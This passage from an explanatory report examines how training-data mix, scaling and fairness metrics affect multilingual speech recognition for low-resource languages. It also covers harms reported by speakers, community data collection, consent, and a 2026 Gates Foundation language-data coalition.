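Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the cost more precisely, also on text. Their study includes 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For the part about the number of languages, they sampled all languages equally and fitted this formula for the loss on one language:

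$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text per language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity. Its exponent $\phi$ is 0.11, so adding languages increases this loss slightly. The last term is the loss due to limited text. Its exponent $\psi$ is −0.04, so each language needs a little less text of its own when there are more languages.

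According to the formula, a model can cover four times as many languages with no loss of accuracy if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training compute grows with parameters times text, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take four times as much compute as the original one. The harm from sharing capacity among more languages and the benefit of transfer between them therefore nearly cancel out.

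Averages hide large differences between pairs of languages. Longpre and colleagues scored each pair by how much text a model needed to match a single-language model when it was trained equally on both languages. A score of zero meant neither help nor harm, and a negative score meant interference. The mean was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so most of these pairs interfered somewhat, but those that shared a script interfered less on average. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

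Speech models may differ here, because languages with different scripts still share many sounds. Script matters when the model writes the transcript, but an encoder can learn sounds from Hindi that are useful for Urdu. The formula also assumes equal sampling and does not account for repeated text, so it cannot predict what happens to a language with ten hours of recordings in a very uneven mix.

In the closest speech experiment, Li and colleagues added 17 languages to their 1-billion-parameter model and continued training with natural sampling. The mean WER on the original 15 languages rose only from 9.07% to 9.15%. Over all 32, the joint model averaged 11.57%, compared with 11.87% for separate models. Filipino had 130.6 hours of speech, or 0.03% of the data, and a separate model for it overfitted so badly that the researchers abandoned it. The joint model had a WER of 13.8% on Filipino without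 any extra sampling. Filipino may have benefited from Malay, a related language with 7,600 hours.

### When a dominant language helps a rare one

Some experiments on text suggest that an uneven mix of languages can itself improve transfer. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) made artificial languages by cloning English. Each clone has the same grammar and meanings but a separate set of token codes, so the codes do not link a word in one clone to its equivalent in another. Real languages differ in more than their vocabulary, so the clones give a rough estimate of how much transfer is possible when vocabulary is the only difference.

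The small language models in these experiments were trained on 1.2 billion tokens, split between two clones of the same language or between English and French. The table gives the perplexity on the rarer language, or on one of the two if the split was even. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. The last column is for a single-language model trained on the same amount of that language. English and French perplexities are not comparable.

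| Languages | Split | Joint model | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two English clones | 50/50 | 26.1 | 25.3 |
| Two English clones | 90/10 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 50/50 | 19.4 (French) | 18.4 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 90/10 | 31.9 (French) | 34.1 |
| English and French, some shared tokens | 50/50 | 19.0 (French) | 18.4 |
| English and French, some shared tokens | 90/10 | 29.0 (French) | 34.1 |

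With an even split, each clone did slightly worse than it would have alone, even though the two were the same language. With a 90/10 split, the rarer clone did as well as a single-language model trained on about twice as much text. Its gradients were also more similar to the dominant clone's, with an average cosine of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the even split. A dominant language may lead the model to develop one set of internal features that the rarer language can use, whereas with two equal languages the model may develop a separate set for each.

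The rarer clone still did worse with 10% of the text (a perplexity of 32.8) than with 50% (26.1). Changing the split also changed how much distinct text each clone had, whereas rebalancing in speech usually means repeating the same recordings. The benefit of having a dominant language is therefore compatible with the finding that more even sampling helps low-resource languages.

Two other results are harder to reconcile with it, because the under-represented languages also did better with an uneven mix. With ten clones, the nine rare ones did better when each had an eighteenth of the text and the other clone had half (perplexity 33.4) than when all ten had equal shares (35.7), despite having little more than half as much text. And when the researchers trained on 4.8 billion tokens, both clones in a pair did better with a 90/10 split than with an even one.

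The effect was much weaker for English and French. French with a tenth of the text gained only 5% in efficiency when the two languages had separate tokens, and 27% when they shared some. A larger model increased the gain, but it shrank with longer training and eventually disappeared. The researchers found no sign that the uneven split made the gradients of the two real languages more similar, and they consider it unproven that imbalance improves transfer between real languages.

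Whether a small language gains more from one dominant language than from several equal ones is even less certain for speech than for text. The rare clones still had about 67 million tokens each, whereas ten hours of speech at 150 words a minute contain about 90,000 words. The English clones also share meanings and word order, which a recogniser relies on less than a text model does because the audio already determines most of what it should write. However, languages also share sounds, which could make transfer easier in speech. To settle the question, researchers would have to hold a small language's recordings fixed and change how the remaining speech is divided, with one dominant language in some models and several equal ones in others.

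### More of the same speech, or speech of a new kind

To test the effect of more data, Chen, Tian and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter OWLS models on random portions of the 180,000 hours, starting at 11,250 hours. The languages' shares stayed roughly the same while the total grew 16-fold. Accuracy improved at first for most languages, but many, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, gained little between 22,500 and 180,000 hours. Accuracy fell for Cantonese and some others.

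Despite this plateau, a larger model could learn more from the same recordings. With all 180,000 hours, enlarging the model from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters lowered the error rate from 49.4% to 38.5% on Korean and from 25.8% to 17.9% on Dutch. The 1-billion-parameter model may have been too small, or trained for too few steps, to use all the speech. Chen, Tian and colleagues suggest that limited capacity is why English-to-German translation also got worse with more data.

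The researchers then added another 180,000 hours of speech from YODAS, a collection of YouTube recordings. Accuracy improved greatly for Korean, Polish and Dutch, and the researchers conclude that more speech soon stops helping unless it is also more varied. The Korean result is weak evidence for this, because YODAS increased the transcribed Korean speech from 1,000 hours to almost 12,000 and raised its share of the training data about fivefold. The Dutch result is better evidence, because accuracy improved with only 70% more Dutch speech, even though its share fell from about 1.1% to 0.9%. An earlier eightfold increase in the original kind of Dutch speech had helped little.

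Most low-resource languages gained almost no speech from YODAS. It added 75,000 hours of English but only 25 seconds of Lao and no Zulu, so these languages' share of the data fell. Developers usually have to collect new speech specifically for them.

Keren and colleagues trained the 7B-LLM model with and without the recordings collected for the project, which include the commissioned speech and the Common Voice recordings that Meta helped to fund. These recordings total about 5,300 hours, less than 5% of the transcribed speech. Adding them lowered the mean CER from 47.0% to 22.6% on languages that no other source covered, and from 39.5% to 11.5% on 13 languages that other sources also covered.

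The model therefore improved more on languages it had already learned. The older recordings of these languages were mostly clear, read speech, while the new ones were more spontaneous and often noisy. The test recordings also came from the new collections, so without the new training data the model had hardly encountered the kind of speech it was tested on. The new recordings would probably have helped these 13 languages much less if the test had used clearly read sentences.

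For the other languages, the comparison is between some transcribed speech, typically about ten hours, and none. It shows that a small collection can halve the error rate, but not how much another ten hours would help. It also doesn't separate the effect of the recordings from that of the language's share of the training data, which rose from zero at the same time.

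## Fairness between languages and the effects on speakers

A more even language mix, or a training method that favours the worst-performing language, usually raises accuracy for some languages and lowers it for others. Developers tend to compare such systems using a single average across languages. Their choice of average determines how much errors for one language's speakers count relative to errors for another's.

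### Three ways to score the same two systems

Suppose three languages have 1 billion, 100 million and 1 million speakers, and a developer can release only one of two systems. All the figures are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, 1,000 million speakers | 4% | 6% |
| Error rate, 100 million speakers | 20% | 16% |
| Error rate, 1 million speakers | 60% | 40% |
| Average over languages | 28.0% | 20.7% |
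| Average over speakers | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Worst-language error | 60% | 40% |

System B wins on the average over languages and on worst-language error. System A wins if each language counts in proportion to its speakers:

$$\frac{1000 \times 4 + 100 \times 20 + 1 \times 60}{1101} \approx 5.5$$

The speaker average weights every person equally. If everyone dictated 100 words a day, system A would make about 6.1 billion errors a day and system B about 7.6 billion. But the smallest language hardly affects this average. Removing all its errors would lower system A's average by 0.05 points, no more than lowering the largest language's error rate from 4% to 3.94%.

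Weighting the average error rate by actual use instead of by number of speakers would be worse for small languages. Most people who get a 60% error rate will stop using the software, and the average will then fall because it no longer includes their errors.

The average over languages counts every language community equally. That suits people who want to keep small languages in use, and researchers who want to know how well a method works on a typical language. But in the example, it gives a speaker of the smallest language 1,000 times the weight of a speaker of the largest. The average also depends on what counts as a language. Keren and colleagues note that the international standard has a single code for the Malay group, which covers 36 other codes, including those for Indonesian and Minangkabau. Scoring these separately would give the group 36 times as much weight.

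Worst-language error gives priority to the people whom a system serves worst. Used alone, it can lead to strange choices. A system with a 39% error rate on all three languages would rank above system B, although it would be far worse for 1,100 million people and only one point better for the remaining million. It would also have no gap between languages, so the size of the gap is not a safe measure either. The worst language can also be a large one. When researchers tried *CTC-DRO* on 18 languages, recognition improved for Mandarin and worsened for Swati.

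Developers could compromise between these standards by weighting each language by its number of speakers raised to some power, much as the sampling exponent does with hours. With an exponent of 0.5, systems A and B are almost tied, at 9.07% and 9.14%. Developers could also count the languages below some error rate, as Keren and colleagues do with a CER of 10%. Systems A and B each have one language below 10%. With a cut-off of 17%, B has two and A has one, while with a cut-off of 5%, A has one and B has none.

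### The training mix that each standard favours

Each standard also favours a different mix of training data. As a rough illustration, suppose that a language's error rate is proportional to $p^{-1/4}$, where $p$ is its share of the training examples. This is the line that fitted Whisper's results, applied here to changes in the share. Suppose also that all the languages are equally difficult and do not affect one another. If $s_l$ is the number of people who speak language $l$, the best mix for the speaker average minimises

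$$\sum_l s_l\, p_l^{-1/4}$$

with shares that add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a few examples from one language to another no longer changes the total, which requires

$$p_l \propto s_l^{4/5}$$

The three languages would then get 86.0%, 13.6% and 0.34% of the examples. The smallest has 0.09% of the speakers, so even counting every speaker equally would give it nearly four times its share of the population, because extra examples reduce errors most in languages that have few examples. Under the same assumptions, minimising either the average error across languages or the error in the worst-performing language would mean giving each language a third of the examples.

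A real training mix would need to account for transfer and interference between languages, and for the falling value of repeated recordings. But today's supply of recordings matches none of these standards. XLS-R's training data had 140 times as many hours of Maltese as of Hindi, although Hindi has far more speakers. Written text has a similar imbalance. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have too little text online. Counting speakers equally would therefore give a reason to collect much more Hindi, but probably less reason to collect Swati.

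### Gaps between speakers of the same language

Average accuracy for a language can hide differences between groups of its speakers. Zee, Zee and Søgaard (2024) compared speakers by gender and age, using Whisper and MMS models of several sizes on VoxPopuli and Common Voice, in *Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models*. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the largest disparities between groups grew with the logarithm of model size. Differences between male and female adolescents were often significant.

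This is compatible with the conclusion Chen, Tian and colleagues drew from OWLS, that larger models reduce bias between languages, because the OWLS figures compare whole languages and Zee and colleagues compared groups of people. Suppose a small model has an error rate of 12% for both men and women in one language and 60% for both in another. A larger model might have error rates of 6% for men and 10% for women in the first language, and 36% and 44% in the second. The average gap between the languages has shrunk from 48 points to 32, while gaps of 4 and 8 points have opened between men and women. The larger model also makes fewer errors for everyone, so a system can become less equal without becoming worse for any group.

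*On Mitigating Performance Disparities in Multilingual Speech Recognition*, a follow-up on gender by Swain, Van Zee and Søgaard, compared ways of fine-tuning models of different sizes. Larger models did slightly better on female speakers than on male speakers with every method. Group DRO was less accurate than adapter fusion, which combines several adapters and gave the best balance between accuracy and equality.

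Gaps like these may not carry over to other recordings. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues argue in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All* that the gaps arise from the combination of model, data and task, and that a correction designed for one kind of speech may not work on another. For many low-resource languages, nobody can measure the gaps yet. The Common Voice data that Lau and colleagues examined had only one Zulu speaker, so nobody could use it to compare Zulu-speaking men and women.

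### Harm that people have reported

How much an error matters depends on why the speaker needed the transcript and whether they could type, change language or ask a person instead. Researchers have published error rates for more than a thousand languages, but there is much less evidence about how the errors affected speakers.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Liang's survey of speakers in four US dialect communities about their experience of speech recognition. They described changing how they spoke, exaggerating their pronunciation and managing their frustration. Some blamed themselves, even though they knew that the technology had been built without people like them in mind. Some had given up on it, at rates that varied between communities. Word error rate does not measure any of these effects. People whose language has little training speech may have similar experiences, but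 many of them have no recogniser at all, so the survey cannot show how much they lose.

*肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識* (林, 2026) describes a week-long test of a voice assistant by the Kenyan company MsingiAI with farmers in Busia and Ahero. The farmers called it from ordinary phones and could switch between Swahili and English. MsingiAI noted problems with background noise and occasional hallucinations, meaning output with no basis in what the caller said. The company plans to have the assistant ask callers to clarify what it did not catch, among other improvements. Callers pay for their time on the phone, so each repetition costs them money.

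A low error rate on a benchmark would not have ruled out these problems. 林 also reports that another team had reached a WER of 3.24% on 1,000 Swahili recordings from Common Voice, whose speakers were not in the labelled training data. Common Voice is mainly read speech, whereas people on the phone hesitate, correct themselves and change language in the middle of a sentence or even a word. Local accents also change how people pronounce place names. If the recogniser misses a place name or the word "not", the assistant may base its answer on the mistake.

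*Paza* reports that speech systems also failed often in everyday conditions during Microsoft's Project Gecko, which built AI tools for farmers in Africa and India. Microsoft's researchers then fine-tuned recognisers for six Kenyan languages, including Dholuo, Maasai and Somali, and had farmers test them on the kind of mobile phone they use. The farmers also told the researchers which errors disrupted them most, something a benchmark that counts every wrong word equally cannot show.

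These trials document failures and inconvenience, but they do not establish that a farmer lost a crop or a payment because of a transcription error, or that a language's small share of the training data caused the failures. Noise, poor phone lines and mixed languages can cause errors even in a recogniser trained on plenty of speech.

### Harm that people expect

Many of the most serious examples are warnings about what could happen. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation warned that a model trained on unrepresentative data could take a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water had broken and translate it into English as "thrown away water" (ABC News, *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI*, 2026). The example is plausible, but it concerns translation, which can fail even when speech recognition is perfect.

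In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a system that performs well on average misses a warning sign in a Somali-speaking patient recovering from surgery. Hussein proposes that clinicians decide in advance which failures are critical, and that any such failure should block the system's release, however good its other results. This is similar to the worst-language standard, but applied to kinds of error instead of languages. Such a rule might be necessary because an error can be serious and still barely change the WER. For example, if a patient speaks 200 words and the system omits only the "not" in "the wound is not healing", the transcript reverses the patient's meaning, but the WER is only 0.5%. Hussein's proposal has not yet been tested with patients.

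AI transcription tools make errors in health care even in English, which has abundant training data. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) reports a warning from Healthwatch England that tools used by doctors get the names of drugs and diagnoses wrong. Patients often noticed the errors themselves. Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, expects errors to be more likely when patients speak little English, have complicated medical histories or attend with other people. The patients least able to check an English transcript may therefore face the most errors, but Healthwatch's warning does not measure that difference.

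In *Lost in translation* (Mazodze, 2026), South African researchers and local suppliers say that imported voice assistants handle the country's accents and languages badly. The suppliers may well be right about their market, but they compete with the imports and so have an interest in saying this.

Estimates of how many people are affected count those without a usable service. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that helps aid agencies communicate in local languages, estimates in *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* that around four billion people lack access to voice technology. *Language and digital humanitarian action*, from the mobile operators' association GSMA, says that the limited range of languages in digital aid services excludes millions of people in crises. Many of these people speak a second language or have someone to help them, so the number who are harmed is unknown.

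### Rohingya

Language barriers can exclude people in an emergency, as they did in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. Nearly 650,000 people fled there from Myanmar within a few months in 2017, joining more than 200,000 who had arrived earlier. Almost two-thirds of the Rohingya in one survey could not communicate with aid providers, according to Devex's *Aid groups desperate to communicate effectively with 1 million Rohingya refugees*. This exclusion happened because aid agencies lacked people who spoke the language, not because of speech recognition.

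CLEAR Global's *Learning review of language inclusion in the Rohingya response* (2023) describes a perception that language barriers had fallen after five more years of work, but that more progress was still needed. It also highlights spoken communication in Rohingya and differences in how well women and men understand second languages. A service in a better-resourced neighbouring language could therefore reach one sex more easily than the other.

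Voice technology could help people who cannot read the information that agencies provide. In *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies*, Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues draw on CLEAR Global's work with community linguists to explain what developers would need to know before building it. For Rohingya, which has between 1.8 and 2.8 million speakers, a developer has to choose which variety to support and which script to write, check that the system works for women as well as men, and find out if its output is good enough for people to understand one another. Kemp and colleagues argue that developers cannot answer these questions with any automated benchmark. They fear that systems built on assumptions could further exclude the people they are meant to help.

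Their argument bears on which varieties and speakers to record in the first few hours. Ten hours in the wrong variety, or only from men, would raise Rohingya's share of the training data just as much as ten well-chosen hours would.

### Error rates when spelling varies

Spelling differences can count as errors, as with the Māori sentence that scored a 40% WER because of one space. If three words in every ten have two equally common spellings, and the system and the person who wrote the test transcript choose between them independently, the WER will average 15% even if the system recognises every word.

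Speakers of isiXhosa in South Africa often write differently from the standard taught in schools and from one another. Keren and colleagues found that spelling inconsistencies were among the most frequent faults in the transcripts they commissioned, which they attribute to the lack of standard spelling in many low-resource languages. These inconsistencies can distort comparisons between languages as well as individual scores.

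One remedy is to accept several correct transcripts for each recording. Someone must still decide which variants are acceptable, and Kemp and colleagues leave that question open, along with who should set a standard where none exists. If outsiders choose the standard, it may be easy to score against but unfamiliar to the people who have to read it.

Average error rates can also make a system look better than it is. Liang fine-tuned XLS-R and MMS on five endangered languages with varying amounts of speech. Both models still had trouble with tone, nasal sounds and consonant length, but the overall error rates obscured this. Where tone distinguishes words, a single wrong accent mark can change the meaning of a sentence but barely raise the CER.

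The averages exclude some languages. Keren and colleagues included only languages with an established writing system, meaning one that speakers use often and can understand. An online catalogue of scripts has too little information about how people write 2,586 of the languages it lists. Some of these languages have writing systems, but until somebody documents those systems, even a worst-language score will leave out their speakers.

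### Paying people to record and transcribe

Developers can respond to these problems by paying communities to produce recordings. For the commissioned part of Omnilingual ASR, local organisations recruited and paid native speakers. The team supplied more than 1,500 questions, such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances, so that speakers could skip any they disliked. The team also asked speakers not to reveal personal information.

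Transcription is a large part of the cost. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, spent a month in the field with ten native speakers of Bambara, a language of Mali. The transcribers corrected automatic transcripts of 53 hours of speech, which took an average of 30 hours of work per hour of speech. At that rate, Meta's 3,350 commissioned hours would need about 100,000 hours of transcription, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person. The rate will vary with the language and the quality of the automatic draft.

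Volunteers can also collect speech cheaply. DOLMA-NLP's *Community-Driven ASR* (2025) describes a chatbot that showed people sentences to read, let them listen to their recordings and checked the sound quality. It collected over 40 hours in six languages, including Gilaki, Hawrami and Zazaki. Only Zazaki was already on Common Voice or similar platforms, with three hours. Reading prepared text avoids most of the transcription work, but it brings back the problem of unfamiliar speech when people use the recogniser for conversation.

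Forty hours for six languages is an average of under seven hours each. Fine-tuning a separate copy of an Omnilingual model on a similar amount of data roughly halved the mean error rate. A community with the skills and computing power to adapt a model itself could therefore gain a great deal from a small collection of recordings. The same recordings would have little effect on a large joint model trained with natural sampling.

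### Consent and ownership

Paying speakers does not determine who controls the recordings afterwards. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) recommends explaining to people how developers will use their language data and involving communities in decisions about its applications. It adds that some communities may not want or need the technology. In some places, for instance, a tool that matches a spoken question to existing recordings might be more useful than one that produces text.

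Scraping speech from the internet skips these decisions. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs Mozilla Data Collective, described scraping to the Associated Press as the "original sin" of many AI tools. Her organisation's platform lets communities share language data on terms they choose.

Open licences make it easy for researchers to include a small language, but its speakers then have difficulty influencing how the recordings are used. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026) offers recordings in Rakhine, a language of western Myanmar, under CC0, a licence by which rights holders give up their copyright. The accompanying terms forbid users to identify the speakers or share the dataset elsewhere. They list training a recogniser among the intended uses, and CC0 does not require a company that does so to pay the speakers or share its model with them.

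Critics describe such one-sided use of a community's data as extraction. Keren and colleagues accept the risk but argue that refusing to build speech recognition is also a decision with harmful consequences. Oral archives remain hard to search, and speakers go without dictation, subtitles and voice-based aids for disabled people. Younger people may move to a dominant language because it has better digital tools. Keren and colleagues cite earlier work for these effects and do not measure them. The claim about younger people is especially hard to test because schools, jobs and migration also influence which language people use.

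The reply is a good answer to the view that doing nothing is harmless. It is less persuasive as a defence of any particular data collection, because a community could reject one company's terms and still want a recogniser. Meta openly released its models and the recordings it commissioned, so local groups can adapt the models, including versions small enough for cheap devices. But everyone else can use the recordings too, and speakers who later regret taking part cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

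Stronger data rights would mainly let a language community, rather than a company, decide whether its recordings are used to train the company's joint model. They would not by themselves give the language more weight in training. If the community withheld its recordings, its language's share of the joint model's training data would fall, perhaps to zero, but the community could still fine-tune its own model using only examples in its language.

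### The September 2026 commitment

On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a joint commitment with 60 initial signatories, among them Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank, Mozilla Data Collective and African and Indian language organisations. The goal, set out in the foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), is for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in AI models to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The signatories plan to build shared, openly licensed language data, measure progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy, consent and communities' control over their data.

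They have yet to work out the coalition's structure and governance, but expect to do so over the following year. A secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and the foundation may press members to fill gaps. Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments told the Associated Press that the company's products lag in many African languages. That acknowledgement is useful, but the press release gives no error rates for current systems or targets for any language.

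How the signatories measure progress could determine who benefits. A goal stated in numbers of people, like the speaker average, gives little weight to small languages. Leaving out 500 languages with 100,000 speakers each would affect 50 million people, only about 1.5% of the 3.4 billion. Even if the coalition intends to reach everyone, its members will have reason to start with the largest languages, where each hour of recording can serve the most people. Counting languages instead would favour spreading the money more widely.

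New recordings for some languages will also shrink the shares of others unless developers adjust the sampling. Google, for example, is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India. That exceeds the 120,710 hours of transcribed speech that Keren and colleagues report for Omnilingual ASR. The table shows how different additions to a collection of that size would change the share of a language with five hours under natural sampling, assuming every new recording has a transcript.

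| Addition | Total hours | Share of the five-hour language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120,710 | 0.0041% |
| 10 hours for this language | 120,720 | 0.0124% |
| 10 hours for each of 500 languages, including this one | 125,710 | 0.0119% |
| 150,000 hours for other languages | 270,710 | 0.0018% |

Adding ten hours of speech in the language would triple its share of the training data, even if 499 other languages also gained ten hours each. Adding a very large collection of speech in other languages would cut that share by more than half without removing any of the language's recordings. Its accuracy might still improve if some of the new speech were in a closely related language.

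The four areas of work do not cover how developers should sample the shared data. Each laboratory can still choose its own language mix and will probably tune it to whichever benchmark the coalition adopts. Publishing every language's error rate and its share of the training mix would let outsiders calculate the average they think is fair and see which languages lost accuracy in exchange for gains in others.
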